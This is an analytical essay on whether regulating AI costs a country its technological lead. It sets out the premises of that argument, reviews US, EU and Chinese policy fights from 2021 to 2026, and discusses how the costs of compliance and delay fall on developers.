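# Does regulating AI cost a country its lead? The competitiveness argument and the evidence

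## What the argument claims and what it needs to be true

The competitiveness argument is that regulating AI at home slows domestic developers and so gives a rival country the advantage. People make it in many countries, but most often in the United States, where the rival is nearly always China. The rules in dispute are recent. China began regulating AI in earnest in 2021 and issued a regulation on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) in 2023. The European Union passed its AI Act, a general law on the technology, in 2024. California enacted SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, in September 2025, and US policymakers were still debating a federal framework in October 2026.

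The argument has already changed policy. In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on testing new models, citing the American lead over China, and two weeks later he signed a slimmer version (Sheehan 2026, *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). The "lead" here means how far ahead one country's best models are, measured in time. David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months that June (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

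### The argument at full strength

Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary from the end of 2024, makes most of the case. It argues that rules impose compliance costs in money, staff time and delay. Large companies can absorb these, but start-ups have to cut research to meet them, and some are never founded. Investors and engineers then move to countries with lighter rules. This also harms defence, because the American military has long relied on private breakthroughs in aerospace, chips and computing, while China deliberately passes civilian advances to its armed forces. The commentary adds that American law already covers many of the feared harms, such as discriminatory hiring software, so a new AI law would prevent less than its sponsors think.

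The argument is stronger if AI advances quickly. If capabilities double every six months, as some in the industry say, a six-month review could leave a model obsolete by the day it is approved. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, reject the argument, but they say AI that can improve itself could potentially give a country a durable lead, because its advantages would compound. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that some writers expect the first state with superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, to be able to take over the world. On that view, a rule could lose a country the race by delaying it only a few weeks at the wrong moment.

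Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and summarizes it as "win first, tidy up later". Abiri, a law professor in China, challenges it by asking whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise.

### Five premises

For the conclusion to follow, five things have to be true:

1. A rule costs domestic developers something.
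2. That cost slows the nation, and not only the firm.
3. The rival bears no comparable cost.
4. The country does not recover the lost ground.
5. The lead is worth more than the harm the rule prevents.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and a rough inequality shows how they combine. Let *c* be the delay to the affected developers, in months, and *s* the share of it that reaches the nation's best models. Let *r* be the delay the rival suffers over the same period, *p* the share of the resulting gap that remains when the lead matters, *v* the value of a month's lead, and *h* the value of the harm prevented. The argument succeeds when

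*p* × (*s* × *c* − *r*) × *v* > *h*.

Take a test that holds back every new model for one month. Suppose that developers go on training the next model meanwhile, so that half the delay reaches the frontier (*s* = 0.5), that the rival loses a quarter of a month to rules of its own, and that half the remaining gap closes by itself. The country has then given up an eighth of a month, or about four days. With no overlap, no burden on the rival and no catching up, it has given up the whole month, which is a sixth of a six-month lead. These numbers are invented, but most disputes about the argument are disputes about one of these letters. (The value of a month need not be constant either. If self-improving AI is close, the next month may be worth far more than the last one was.)

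Abiri divides the same argument into three assumptions. "Durable lead" is the assumption that a burst of unregulated development creates a gap that rivals cannot quickly close. "Low drag", despite its name, is the assumption that rules impose costs or delays large enough to matter in the race. "Net strategic benefit", which Abiri also calls net security benefit, is the assumption that being first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

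| Premise | Abiri's assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule costs developers something | Low drag | The rule repays its cost, for example by making approval predictable |
| The cost slows the nation | Low drag, without a separate test | Other domestic developers keep the frontier moving |
| The rival bears no comparable cost | None of its own; China's rules come up under low drag | The rival regulates too, or depends on the leader's models |
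| The lost ground stays lost | Durable lead | Techniques spread and followers catch up within months |
| The lead outweighs the harm | Net strategic benefit | Fast release creates more danger than the lead removes |

The longer list is useful because "low drag" combines claims that need different evidence. One of Abiri's examples is IBM, which reported that adopting data-provenance standards cut the time it needed to clear third-party data by 58 percent. This result comes from one company and concerns an industry standard, so it is slightly relevant to the first premise and barely relevant to the second.

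The premise about the rival can fail in two unrelated ways. China may regulate its own developers, or Chinese progress may depend on American progress, in which case slowing the US would also slow China. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) summarises an analysis that compares the two countries to a speedboat and the water skier behind it. The rope is distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. How much of China's progress depends on distillation is an empirical question that the comparison does not settle.

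The argument also needs two claims that are in tension: that AI moves fast enough for a short delay to matter, and that a lead lasts. As Abiri points out, the pace that makes three months matter also makes last year's best model easy to match. Both claims can hold if something slows followers down, and supporters can point to multibillion-dollar data centres, limits on chip sales, and the cost to customers of switching. But if followers do catch up quickly, a country that loses a month to regulation might win it back quickly too.

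### Which rules, and competitive at what?

"Regulation" covers measures that burden developers to very different degrees, and disclosure rules are the lightest. California's SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. They can publish the required transparency report on the day they release the model, so the law imposes no waiting period. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents this approach as a way to gather evidence for later rules without freezing the technology.

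Pre-release testing takes time and adds paperwork. Sheehan writes that under China's 2023 regulation, developers ask a model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, and it must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". The American order of June 2026 sets up voluntary government tests thirty days before release. Licensing goes further, since a developer may not proceed until a regulator approves, and the regulator may refuse. According to Abiri, China's 2023 draft contained a blanket licensing requirement, which the final version dropped while keeping security assessments.

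Under liability rules, by contrast, a developer releases first and pays later if the product does harm. The cost is hard to predict, but the firm can choose how to prevent the harm. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter post, gives the example of a 1974 American law that limited what cardholders owed for credit card fraud. Card networks were left with the losses, so they built one of the first commercial uses of neural networks to detect suspicious purchases. Privacy rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restrict how firms in any industry, including AI developers, handle personal data.

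Export controls, the legal limits on selling a technology abroad, are a form of regulation that costs domestic sellers money. Abiri cites a loss of $8 billion in quarterly sales at the chip designer Nvidia. But export controls are meant to burden the rival's developers, so they raise *r*, whereas other rules raise *c*. A politician can therefore oppose AI regulation and favour export controls without contradiction, if the objection is to the cost at home rather than to regulation itself.

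"Competitiveness" is just as vague. A country's standing against others can be measured in at least four ways: the capability of its best models, its companies' share of the world market, the adoption of its AI at home and abroad, or military use. Sacks's figure of six to nine months refers to capability. The Heritage Foundation's *You Don’t Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* is concerned with adoption. It argues that China will win "if no one uses U.S. technology", and on that view public trust is a competitive asset.

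A single rule can move these measures in opposite directions. A month of testing might set capability back somewhat but increase adoption, if customers trust what has passed the test. Navigating AI Risks cites the Fukushima accident as a warning about lax regulation, since weak enforcement of safety rules contributed to the disaster and the public backlash devastated Japan's nuclear industry. So a claim that a rule "hurts competitiveness" is incomplete unless its author specifies which kind of competitiveness.

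### Is it an arms race?

Supporters of the argument often call the contest a race, or an arms race. Arbel and Tokson object that AI competition has no finish line. They argue that advances in military technology spread to every country able to build them, and that the only lasting victory would be to disable the rival permanently. In commerce, they see few of the network effects that let a first mover keep its customers. They acknowledge that leads in some technologies have lasted for decades, including stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on chips. Those leads depend on factories and on know-how that nobody can download. They also accept that an American lead in AI is worth having, as in any other competitive industry.

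*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a sharper view, that the race for dominance between the United States and China began as a fiction and that the real contest is between companies, most of them American. Rendall and colleagues also find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but they take the danger of an arms race seriously because a country that races may provoke its rival into racing too.

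The word "race" matters because it suggests two premises that need evidence. In a footrace, the result is final and winning is the only goal. Someone who accepts the word for AI has partly accepted that a country can't regain lost ground and that keeping the lead matters more than preventing harm.

AI laws mostly do not bind armies, though one would also expect them to if the contest were mainly military. Article 2 (*Scope*) of the EU's AI Act, as amended in 2026, exempts systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is public or private. It also exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. According to a contribution to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, other laws may still limit the military exemption, and national security is hard to separate from public security.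 Because the exemption requires exclusive use, a company that sells one product to both soldiers and hospitals must still meet the Act's duties for the hospital use.

California's law is narrower. Its text in AGORA contains no exemption for military suppliers as such, but it excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk and lets developers redact published documents on national security grounds. The federal exclusion was added by amendment, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. China's 2023 regulation, as Sheehan describes it, covers models that the public uses. The direct burden on armed forces is therefore small under all three. A rule can still weaken a military indirectly by slowing the development of commercial models that it buys or adapts, so the military version of the argument depends heavily on the second premise.

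### Four positions

People who believe that regulating AI makes a country lose its lead accept all five premises. *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a 2026 strategy paper from the consultancy American Global Strategies, calls for low regulation and competitive taxes. The consultancy also expects heavy-handed attempts to slow China to backfire, because it thinks the contest depends on who innovates and spreads the technology fastest.

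Others say that countries don't have to choose between regulation and innovation. Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that the gap between American and European technology companies comes from features of the American legal and technological system that are more basic than its lax rules. Bradford is mostly denying the second premise, since she can accept that a rule costs a firm money.

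A third camp holds that the effect of regulation on competitiveness depends on how the rules are designed. Sheehan credits China's narrow, frequently revised rules with leaving room for innovation. He grants that many ideas for regulating AI are bad and would create a lot of paperwork without reducing risk, but argues that the American proposals under serious consideration would burden companies far less than China's rules do. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, reaches a similar conclusion from a free-market perspective, arguing that a federal AI law could help industry provided it overrides the states' differing laws (lawyers call this preemption).

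Finally, one can accept that rules slow development and try to make up for the lost speed. Navigating AI Risks supports guardrails even if they stifle innovation, and relies on chip controls and alliances to protect a lead that looked comfortable in 2023. Rendall and colleagues want unilateral safety work alongside cooperation between the two powers. Neither is certain to work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that American restrictions raised the cost of AI development in China, and that Chinese developers responded with models that need less computing power.

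### How to measure what a rule does

The effect of a rule is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it. Much of the public debate omits this step. Brookings reports that the United States attracted €62.5 billion in private AI investment against €9 billion for the EU and the United Kingdom together, and describes such gaps as the "clear consequences" of regulation and investment. But Europe might have trailed by as much without any rules. It would be just as mistaken to credit regulation for China's progress because China regulated first and caught up afterwards. Sheehan says outright that regulation did not cause the catch-up. The sequence shows that heavy rules and fast progress can coexist, but not whether China would have moved faster without the rules.

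A better method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a regulated group with the change in a similar unregulated group over the same period. Suppose European start-ups closed 60 investment deals per month before a new rule and 48 after it, while American start-ups went from 100 to 95. Europe trailed by 47 deals a month after the rule, but it had already trailed by 40 before it. European deals fell by 12 a month, but the American decline suggests that 5 of those would have been lost without the rule. The rule's estimated effect is therefore a loss of 7 deals a month.

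This method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the rule, and only if the rule doesn't affect the comparison group. The second condition fails when investment moves across the border. If 3 of the deals Europe lost went to American start-ups, and the American total would otherwise have fallen to 92, then Europe's true loss is 4 but the method gives 7. If the rule also binds American firms selling in Europe, the method understates the loss, because the comparison group suffers too. The problem is worse for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, because there are only a handful of developers and no country comparable to the United States without the rule. That is why so much of the evidence comes from older technologies.

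Even a sound estimate of the harm to firms does not measure the harm to a country. The AI Act applies to providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, so the cost of complying falls on American and Chinese companies as well as European ones. Losses can also cancel out within a country when one domestic firm takes customers from another. And a company can avoid harm by moving abroad, which leaves its accounts healthy even though its home country has lost a developer.

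How to measure a rule's effect on competitiveness depends on what the word means. Market share and adoption are totals, so every struggling firm counts a little. A lead in capability depends on the single best model. Closing a hundred small companies might not change that lead this year, while delaying the top three laboratories by a month could cut it by a month. But the small companies may matter later. Arbel and Tokson recall that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. A study that followed only the largest developers for a year or two after a new rule would miss the loss of a small company that might later have taken the lead.

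## How companies and governments have used the argument

In 2021 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". That year he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. When it closed in October, Schmidt and the commission's director founded a privately funded successor with the same goals, so the competitiveness argument still had institutional support in Washington. People used the argument against different rules from year to year.

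### Antitrust and privacy

Facebook's leaders were using the argument before Schmidt, against proposals to break up their company. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which a press photographer caught on camera, included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Zuckerberg also warned that asking people's consent for facial recognition could put American firms behind Chinese ones. The AI Now Institute, in *US-China AI Race* (2023), traced how such remarks grew into organised lobbying. (The institute is a research group that favours stricter rules for large technology companies.)

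In 2021 the House of Representatives was considering several antitrust bills aimed at large technology companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper arguing that the bills posed dangers to national security. The association objected that limits on mergers would bind American firms but not foreign rivals, and that duties to share data might benefit foreign companies. Twelve former security officials then signed a letter making similar arguments. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

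None of the bills became law, but they had other opponents too, and nobody can say how much the China argument contributed to their failure. The argument was awkward at the time because Chinese regulators were pursuing Alibaba and Tencent under China's own antitrust law, which placed a comparable burden on Chinese companies. President Biden also rejected the reasoning directly in his 2021 order on competition, declaring that the answer to foreign monopolies "is not the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

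A year later the US Chamber of Commerce used the argument against a federal privacy bill, which also failed. After ChatGPT appeared, people began applying the argument to AI itself. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said one "peril" of regulation was that American industry might slow down until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". But he also proposed a new agency to license the most capable models, which is among the heaviest forms of regulation anyone has suggested. He was using the argument to influence the design of the rules, but Congress did not pass any.

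### California's SB 1047

The first big fight over a law on frontier models took place in California in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to test for catastrophic risks and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them if a model caused severe harm.

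OpenAI wrote to Wiener that August that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It added that the federal government should handle the risks to national security. Wiener answered that leaving the state would not help a company, because the bill applied to any developer doing business there. Anthropic, which had obtained amendments, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the owner of another AI developer, supported the bill.

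Newsom vetoed it in September. In his veto message, he mentioned that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California and warned against curtailing innovation. But his main objection was that the bill singled out large, expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

If a laboratory joined the exodus OpenAI warned about and moved from San Francisco to Austin, California would lose jobs and tax revenue, but the move would not change the American lead. OpenAI's argument about the national lead therefore depended on its other claim, that the bill would slow development wherever the developers were.

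A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the earlier bill's disclosure duties and dropped most of the rest, and Anthropic endorsed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compares state bills up to June 2026 and concludes that elsewhere, too, the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. If so, the laws now in force should cost the leading developers little, and opponents of state regulation are mostly objecting to laws that might pass later.

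### From Paris to the moratorium

The argument became official American policy in 2025. Within days of taking office, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on the grounds that it threatened the country's technological leadership. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned the Europeans against AI partnerships with authoritarian governments. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed.

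Meanwhile, the White House was collecting proposals for an AI Action Plan. Abiri quotes at length from the replies that companies sent that March. OpenAI described "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", warned that a "patchwork" of state rules could undermine America's position, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google asked outright for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Even Anthropic, which favoured regulation most of the three, wanted the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", and warned that an energy shortage could force American developers to build abroad.

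In May Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". When he announced it, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Altman testified again, this time asking for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

Two weeks later the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that without this moratorium the US would lose the race to China. In the Senate, Cruz changed it so that states would have to choose between federal broadband money and their AI laws. A compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, failed in a dispute over laws that protect children and musicians. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

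That margin shows how little support the moratorium had by the end, but it is weak evidence of what senators thought about the race with China. A senator could fully accept the argument about China and still refuse to override state protections when Congress had nothing to replace them with. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after the compromise collapsed.

### The order against state laws

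Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). This time they tried to use the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The attempt failed in December despite a late push from the White House, according to Roll Call's *With executive order Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025).

On December 11 Trump bypassed Congress and signed an executive order seeking to limit state regulation of AI. "We have the lead, we've got to maintain it," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at the signing, and he called the matter "pass/fail versus China", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Trump warned that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race", as quoted in ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*.

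The text of the White House's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), refers to "adversaries" but does not name China. It makes three complaints about state laws: that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups; that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models; and that some regulate conduct beyond their borders. Only the first has much to do with how fast American AI develops.

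A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump turned to lawsuits and federal funding. He gave the attorney general thirty days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had ninety days to list state AI laws considered "onerous", and states with laws on the list were to lose part of their remaining broadband funding. Trump also told agencies to look into attaching similar conditions to other grants, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.

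The order also called for a bill to override state laws, with exceptions for child safety, most rules on data centres, and the states' own use of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs executive order to combat state AI regulation* reports that technology firms supported the order and that civil rights and consumer groups condemned it. An American Civil Liberties Union lawyer pointed out that a Republican Congress had rejected the policy "not once, but twice". Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, attacked the order from the right in a message quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025).

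ASIS International cites a count of about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. This total overstates the patchwork's burden on developers, since it includes measures on many subjects that don't concern a laboratory training a model. The order did not stop states from legislating. By June 2026 the Illinois legislature had passed its own bill on frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

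### From ninety days to thirty

In spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown extraordinary skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, Trump administration officials drafted an order under which developers could volunteer new models for government testing ninety days before release. Trump cancelled the signing a few hours beforehand. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The order he signed on June 2 shortened the period to thirty days and kept the programme voluntary, according to Sheehan. Sheehan countered Trump's argument by saying that China had caught up under far heavier rules.

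In this case a politician cited the lead, named the rule that threatened it and changed the rule, so it is possible to ask how much of the lead was at stake. If a developer had finished a model and then held it back for the full ninety days, it would have lost a third to a half of the six-to-nine-month lead that David Sacks described, which is a serious loss. But a developer could have declined to take part, or let the government test a nearly finished model while its own staff were still testing it, in which case the delay might have been close to zero. Developers could also have kept working on their next model during the tests. The ninety-day draft could have delayed a release by months only if developers felt unable to refuse and had no work left to do on the model while they waited.

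Sacks gave that estimate on Fox Business six days after the signing. According to Moriarty, Sacks warned that overregulation in Washington could cause the United States to lose its lead. He had been Trump's AI adviser when the December order was written, and that order named his office as a consultant on which state laws to challenge.

In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asked the G20 countries to adopt the "Carolina Principles", under which governments would apply existing law to AI and write new rules only for truly new problems. At the meeting, described in TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*, Musk criticised European regulation, while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, urged the governments to establish safety testing.

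The appeal makes more sense as a bid for market share than as a way to stay ahead. American companies sell AI all over the world, so foreign rules cost them money. But the competitiveness argument implies that a country should welcome regulation by its rivals, because the delay adds to its lead. China had reportedly signed up to the principles, though it had not confirmed this, and if it relaxed its rules as a result, the American lead would shrink.

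Trump went back and forth in his own statements that autumn. On September 14, the Associated Press reported, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The remark to Reuters is the most useful of these, because anyone who accepts guardrails up to some loss of lead has to estimate how much each one would reduce it.

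### Elections and the new Congress

Some of the same companies and investors took the argument into the 2026 elections. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. The fund promised to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. Its main early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who wrote the RAISE Act, a state safety law for frontier models. The fund planned to spend many millions of dollars on advertisements against him, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards.

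After the moratorium failed, proposals for Congress to override state laws became more modest. The White House published a framework in 2026 that would let states keep enforcing general laws against fraud and harm to children but not regulate AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would displace state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but unlike the moratorium it would also impose federal duties on frontier developers.

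One safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. The legal research group LawAI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. LawAI wanted it to override fewer state laws and give the federal government stronger powers. In July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, developed as part of the same project. The act would create a national, risk-based framework for developing and deploying advanced AI, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

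Neither bill got far before the elections. In late September the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Then the Democrats won Congress. They take over in January 2027 and plan bills on independent testing, companies' liability for harm, and the electricity costs that data centres drive up, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trahan, who offered the three-year override in June, is now working on the testing and liability bills.

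Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a bill that Trump opposes will probably fail unless Democrats attach it to a must-pass bill, a tactic Republicans had tried with the opposite aim. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto threat as an opening for light rules that both sides could accept. No federal law currently overrides state AI laws in general, so the states can keep legislating, subject to whatever the task force wins in court.

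### The argument in Europe and China

Europeans make a version of the argument in which the rivals are the United States and China together. It started in May 2023, when Altman said that OpenAI, an American company, might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Within days he said that the company had no plans to leave. The following month more than 150 executives, from companies including Airbus, Renault and Siemens, signed an open letter warning that the draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, after negotiations that changed it considerably.

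In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed one for part of the law, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The resulting amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. It moved the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

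The executives had asked for a two-year delay and got about one year. Competitiveness was one reason for the delay. Another was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were running late, which would have been a reason to delay even if Europe had no rivals. The postponement did little for the developers of Europe's best models, because it left the separate duties for general-purpose models in place. Most of the benefit went to companies that build or use AI for hiring, lending and similar purposes, so any gain in competitiveness should appear in AI adoption.

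Chinese leaders also talk about AI as a contest. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged them to master advanced chips and basic software. Abiri sees Beijing similarly trading regulation for speed, and cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's leniency towards its AI firms may give them a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Some Chinese policy may therefore rest on the same reasoning that Americans use when they cite China as a reason to regulate less. Abiri concedes that the evidence is thinner for China, because Beijing deliberates in private and scholars have to infer its motives from speeches and successive drafts.

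### What came with the argument

Companies have usually used the argument to ask for something as well as to oppose a rule, and competition between countries is often not enough to justify the request.

Supporters of federal preemption often argue for uniform rules and lenient rules together. Their complaint about fifty sets of state rules is a reason to have one set, but not a reason to make it lenient. A demanding federal licensing law would end the patchwork just as well as the "minimally burdensome" standard in Trump's order, so a company that wanted only uniformity could accept either.

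In its 2025 submission, OpenAI also asked the government to protect developers' freedom to train on copyrighted works, arguing that Chinese developers would use the same material without permission. Google made a similar request. If access to data does decide who leads, that is a reason to ensure American developers have access, but it doesn't settle whether they should get it for free. Congress could set a compulsory licence fee or pay authors out of public funds, and developers would still be able to train on the same books.

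AI Now calls the race with China "perhaps the single most productive argument" for government support of AI and related technologies such as chips. It finds a contradiction in advocates who praise American free enterprise over Chinese state direction and then recommend that the American state direct more money to the industry. The contradiction is less serious than AI Now suggests, since somebody can prefer markets in general and still think that a few expensive things, such as chip factories, need public support. But advocates do use the comparison with China selectively, because they cite its subsidies to justify American ones and seldom draw any conclusion from its regulations.

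The industry has never been united behind these requests. Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium and supported SB 1047 and SB 53. However, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose position has changed over the years, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. Musk supported SB 1047 and attacks Europe's law. Hassabis asked the G20 for testing two years after Google had opposed SB 1047. These positions are compatible, because people can reasonably think that one rule is worth the burden it imposes and another is not. They also show that executives with direct knowledge of that burden disagree about its size.

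### What self-interest proves

AI Now's main argument is that industry and national security figures use the AI race as a reason to protect the largest technology companies. Once politicians see these companies as strategic national assets, they become reluctant to regulate them or break them up, and public money meant to open up the industry may strengthen them instead. AI Now's example is a proposed national computing resource for researchers, which was supposed to "democratize" AI but would probably have rented its computers from the few cloud companies that already dominated the field.

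The critique is persuasive about who benefits. It also points out that the argument's advocates were wrong when they claimed that Chinese companies had unregulated access to personal data. By 2023 China had a growing body of data protection law, even if its enforcement was uncertain. AI Now also cites Schmidt's own commission, which had called the concentration of the AI industry a threat to American competitiveness because start-ups had "narrowing paths to growth". On that view, a country that wants to stay ahead has a reason to enforce antitrust law more strictly.

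AI Now does not estimate how much a given rule would slow anyone down. A belief can be true even if Facebook would profit from it, just as the makers of an effective medicine profit when people believe it works.

A speaker's interest affects how much one can learn from their claims. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a bill would make the country lose a meaningful part of its lead. A company that the bill would burden then announces that this would happen. If such companies say this 95 percent of the time when it is true and 90 percent of the time when it is false, the voter should move from 40 percent to about 41. The announcement is almost no evidence for the claim, but it is not evidence against it either, so a critic who treats the company's motive as a refutation is mistaken.

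A company's statements deserve more attention when they go against its own interest, but it can be hard to tell when they do. Anthropic already published safety plans of the kind that SB 53 requires, so complying required less new work from it than from a rival that had none. Large developers may also like rules that small ones cannot afford to follow. AI Now is not neutral either, since it campaigns for structural limits on the industry and would like the China argument to be wrong.

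When a claim comes from someone with a stake in the outcome, the better response is to ask for the details behind it. The companies know how long their safety tests take, how many people work on compliance and how often a legal review has delayed a release. Someone who warns that a rule would make the country lose its lead could be asked for those records and for how many months the rule would take off that lead.

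## How a rule costs a developer money, time and options

The first premise of the competitiveness argument is that a rule costs domestic developers something. Hardly anyone disputes this, but the size of the cost is hard to measure because much of it isn't a direct expense. A rule can delay a release or lead a company to drop a product, and the sales lost as a result don't appear in the company's accounts.

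### Where the costs come from

The most visible cost is compliance work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) separates paperwork from changes to the product itself. For an AI developer, the paperwork might be a published safety report, and the change might be retraining a model that fails a test. Such changes can be expensive. In nuclear plants, extra quality requirements account for an estimated 23 percent of the cost of concrete and 41 percent of the cost of steel. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, since a safety report takes about as long to write for a model with a thousand users as for one with a billion.

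Delay can cost a developer far more than the direct expense of complying with a rule. O'Keefe and Frazier cite the environmental reviews that American law requires before major federal projects. In a 2014 government report, the average review took 1,675 days (over four and a half years) but cost only between $250,000 and $2 million. Suppose an AI model sells for *L* months before its replacement arrives, and a rule delays the model by *d* months without delaying the replacement. The developer loses roughly *d*/*L* of the sales. A one-month delay loses about 4 percent of sales if the model would have sold for two years, but 17 percent if it would have sold for six months, so delay hurts more in AI than in slower industries. A shortage of inspectors can also cause delays. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial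 Intelligence*, warned that organisations qualified to certify AI products for the EU market were "in extremely short supply".

Vague rules add legal uncertainty. New York's original bill on frontier models would have barred developers from deploying "unreasonably" risky ones, and *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) criticised that term. A developer can't know in advance what a court would call unreasonable, so it pays for advice, tests more than it needs to, or waits. Large penalties give developers more reason to be cautious. Fines under the EU's AI Act run up to €35 million or 7 percent of global revenue, according to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025).

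Companies also respond by offering less. Renda and colleagues put the yearly cost of meeting the draft AI Act's main requirements at about €29,000 for a typical high-risk product. A feature that earns €20,000 a year would not be worth keeping in Europe, so its developer would withdraw it or redesign it to fall outside the law. Because the company would then spend nothing on compliance, a survey of compliance spending wouldn't capture the loss. In the United States, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *The high price of regulating AI*, argues that differing state laws push companies either to follow the strictest rules in every product or to release different versions in different states.

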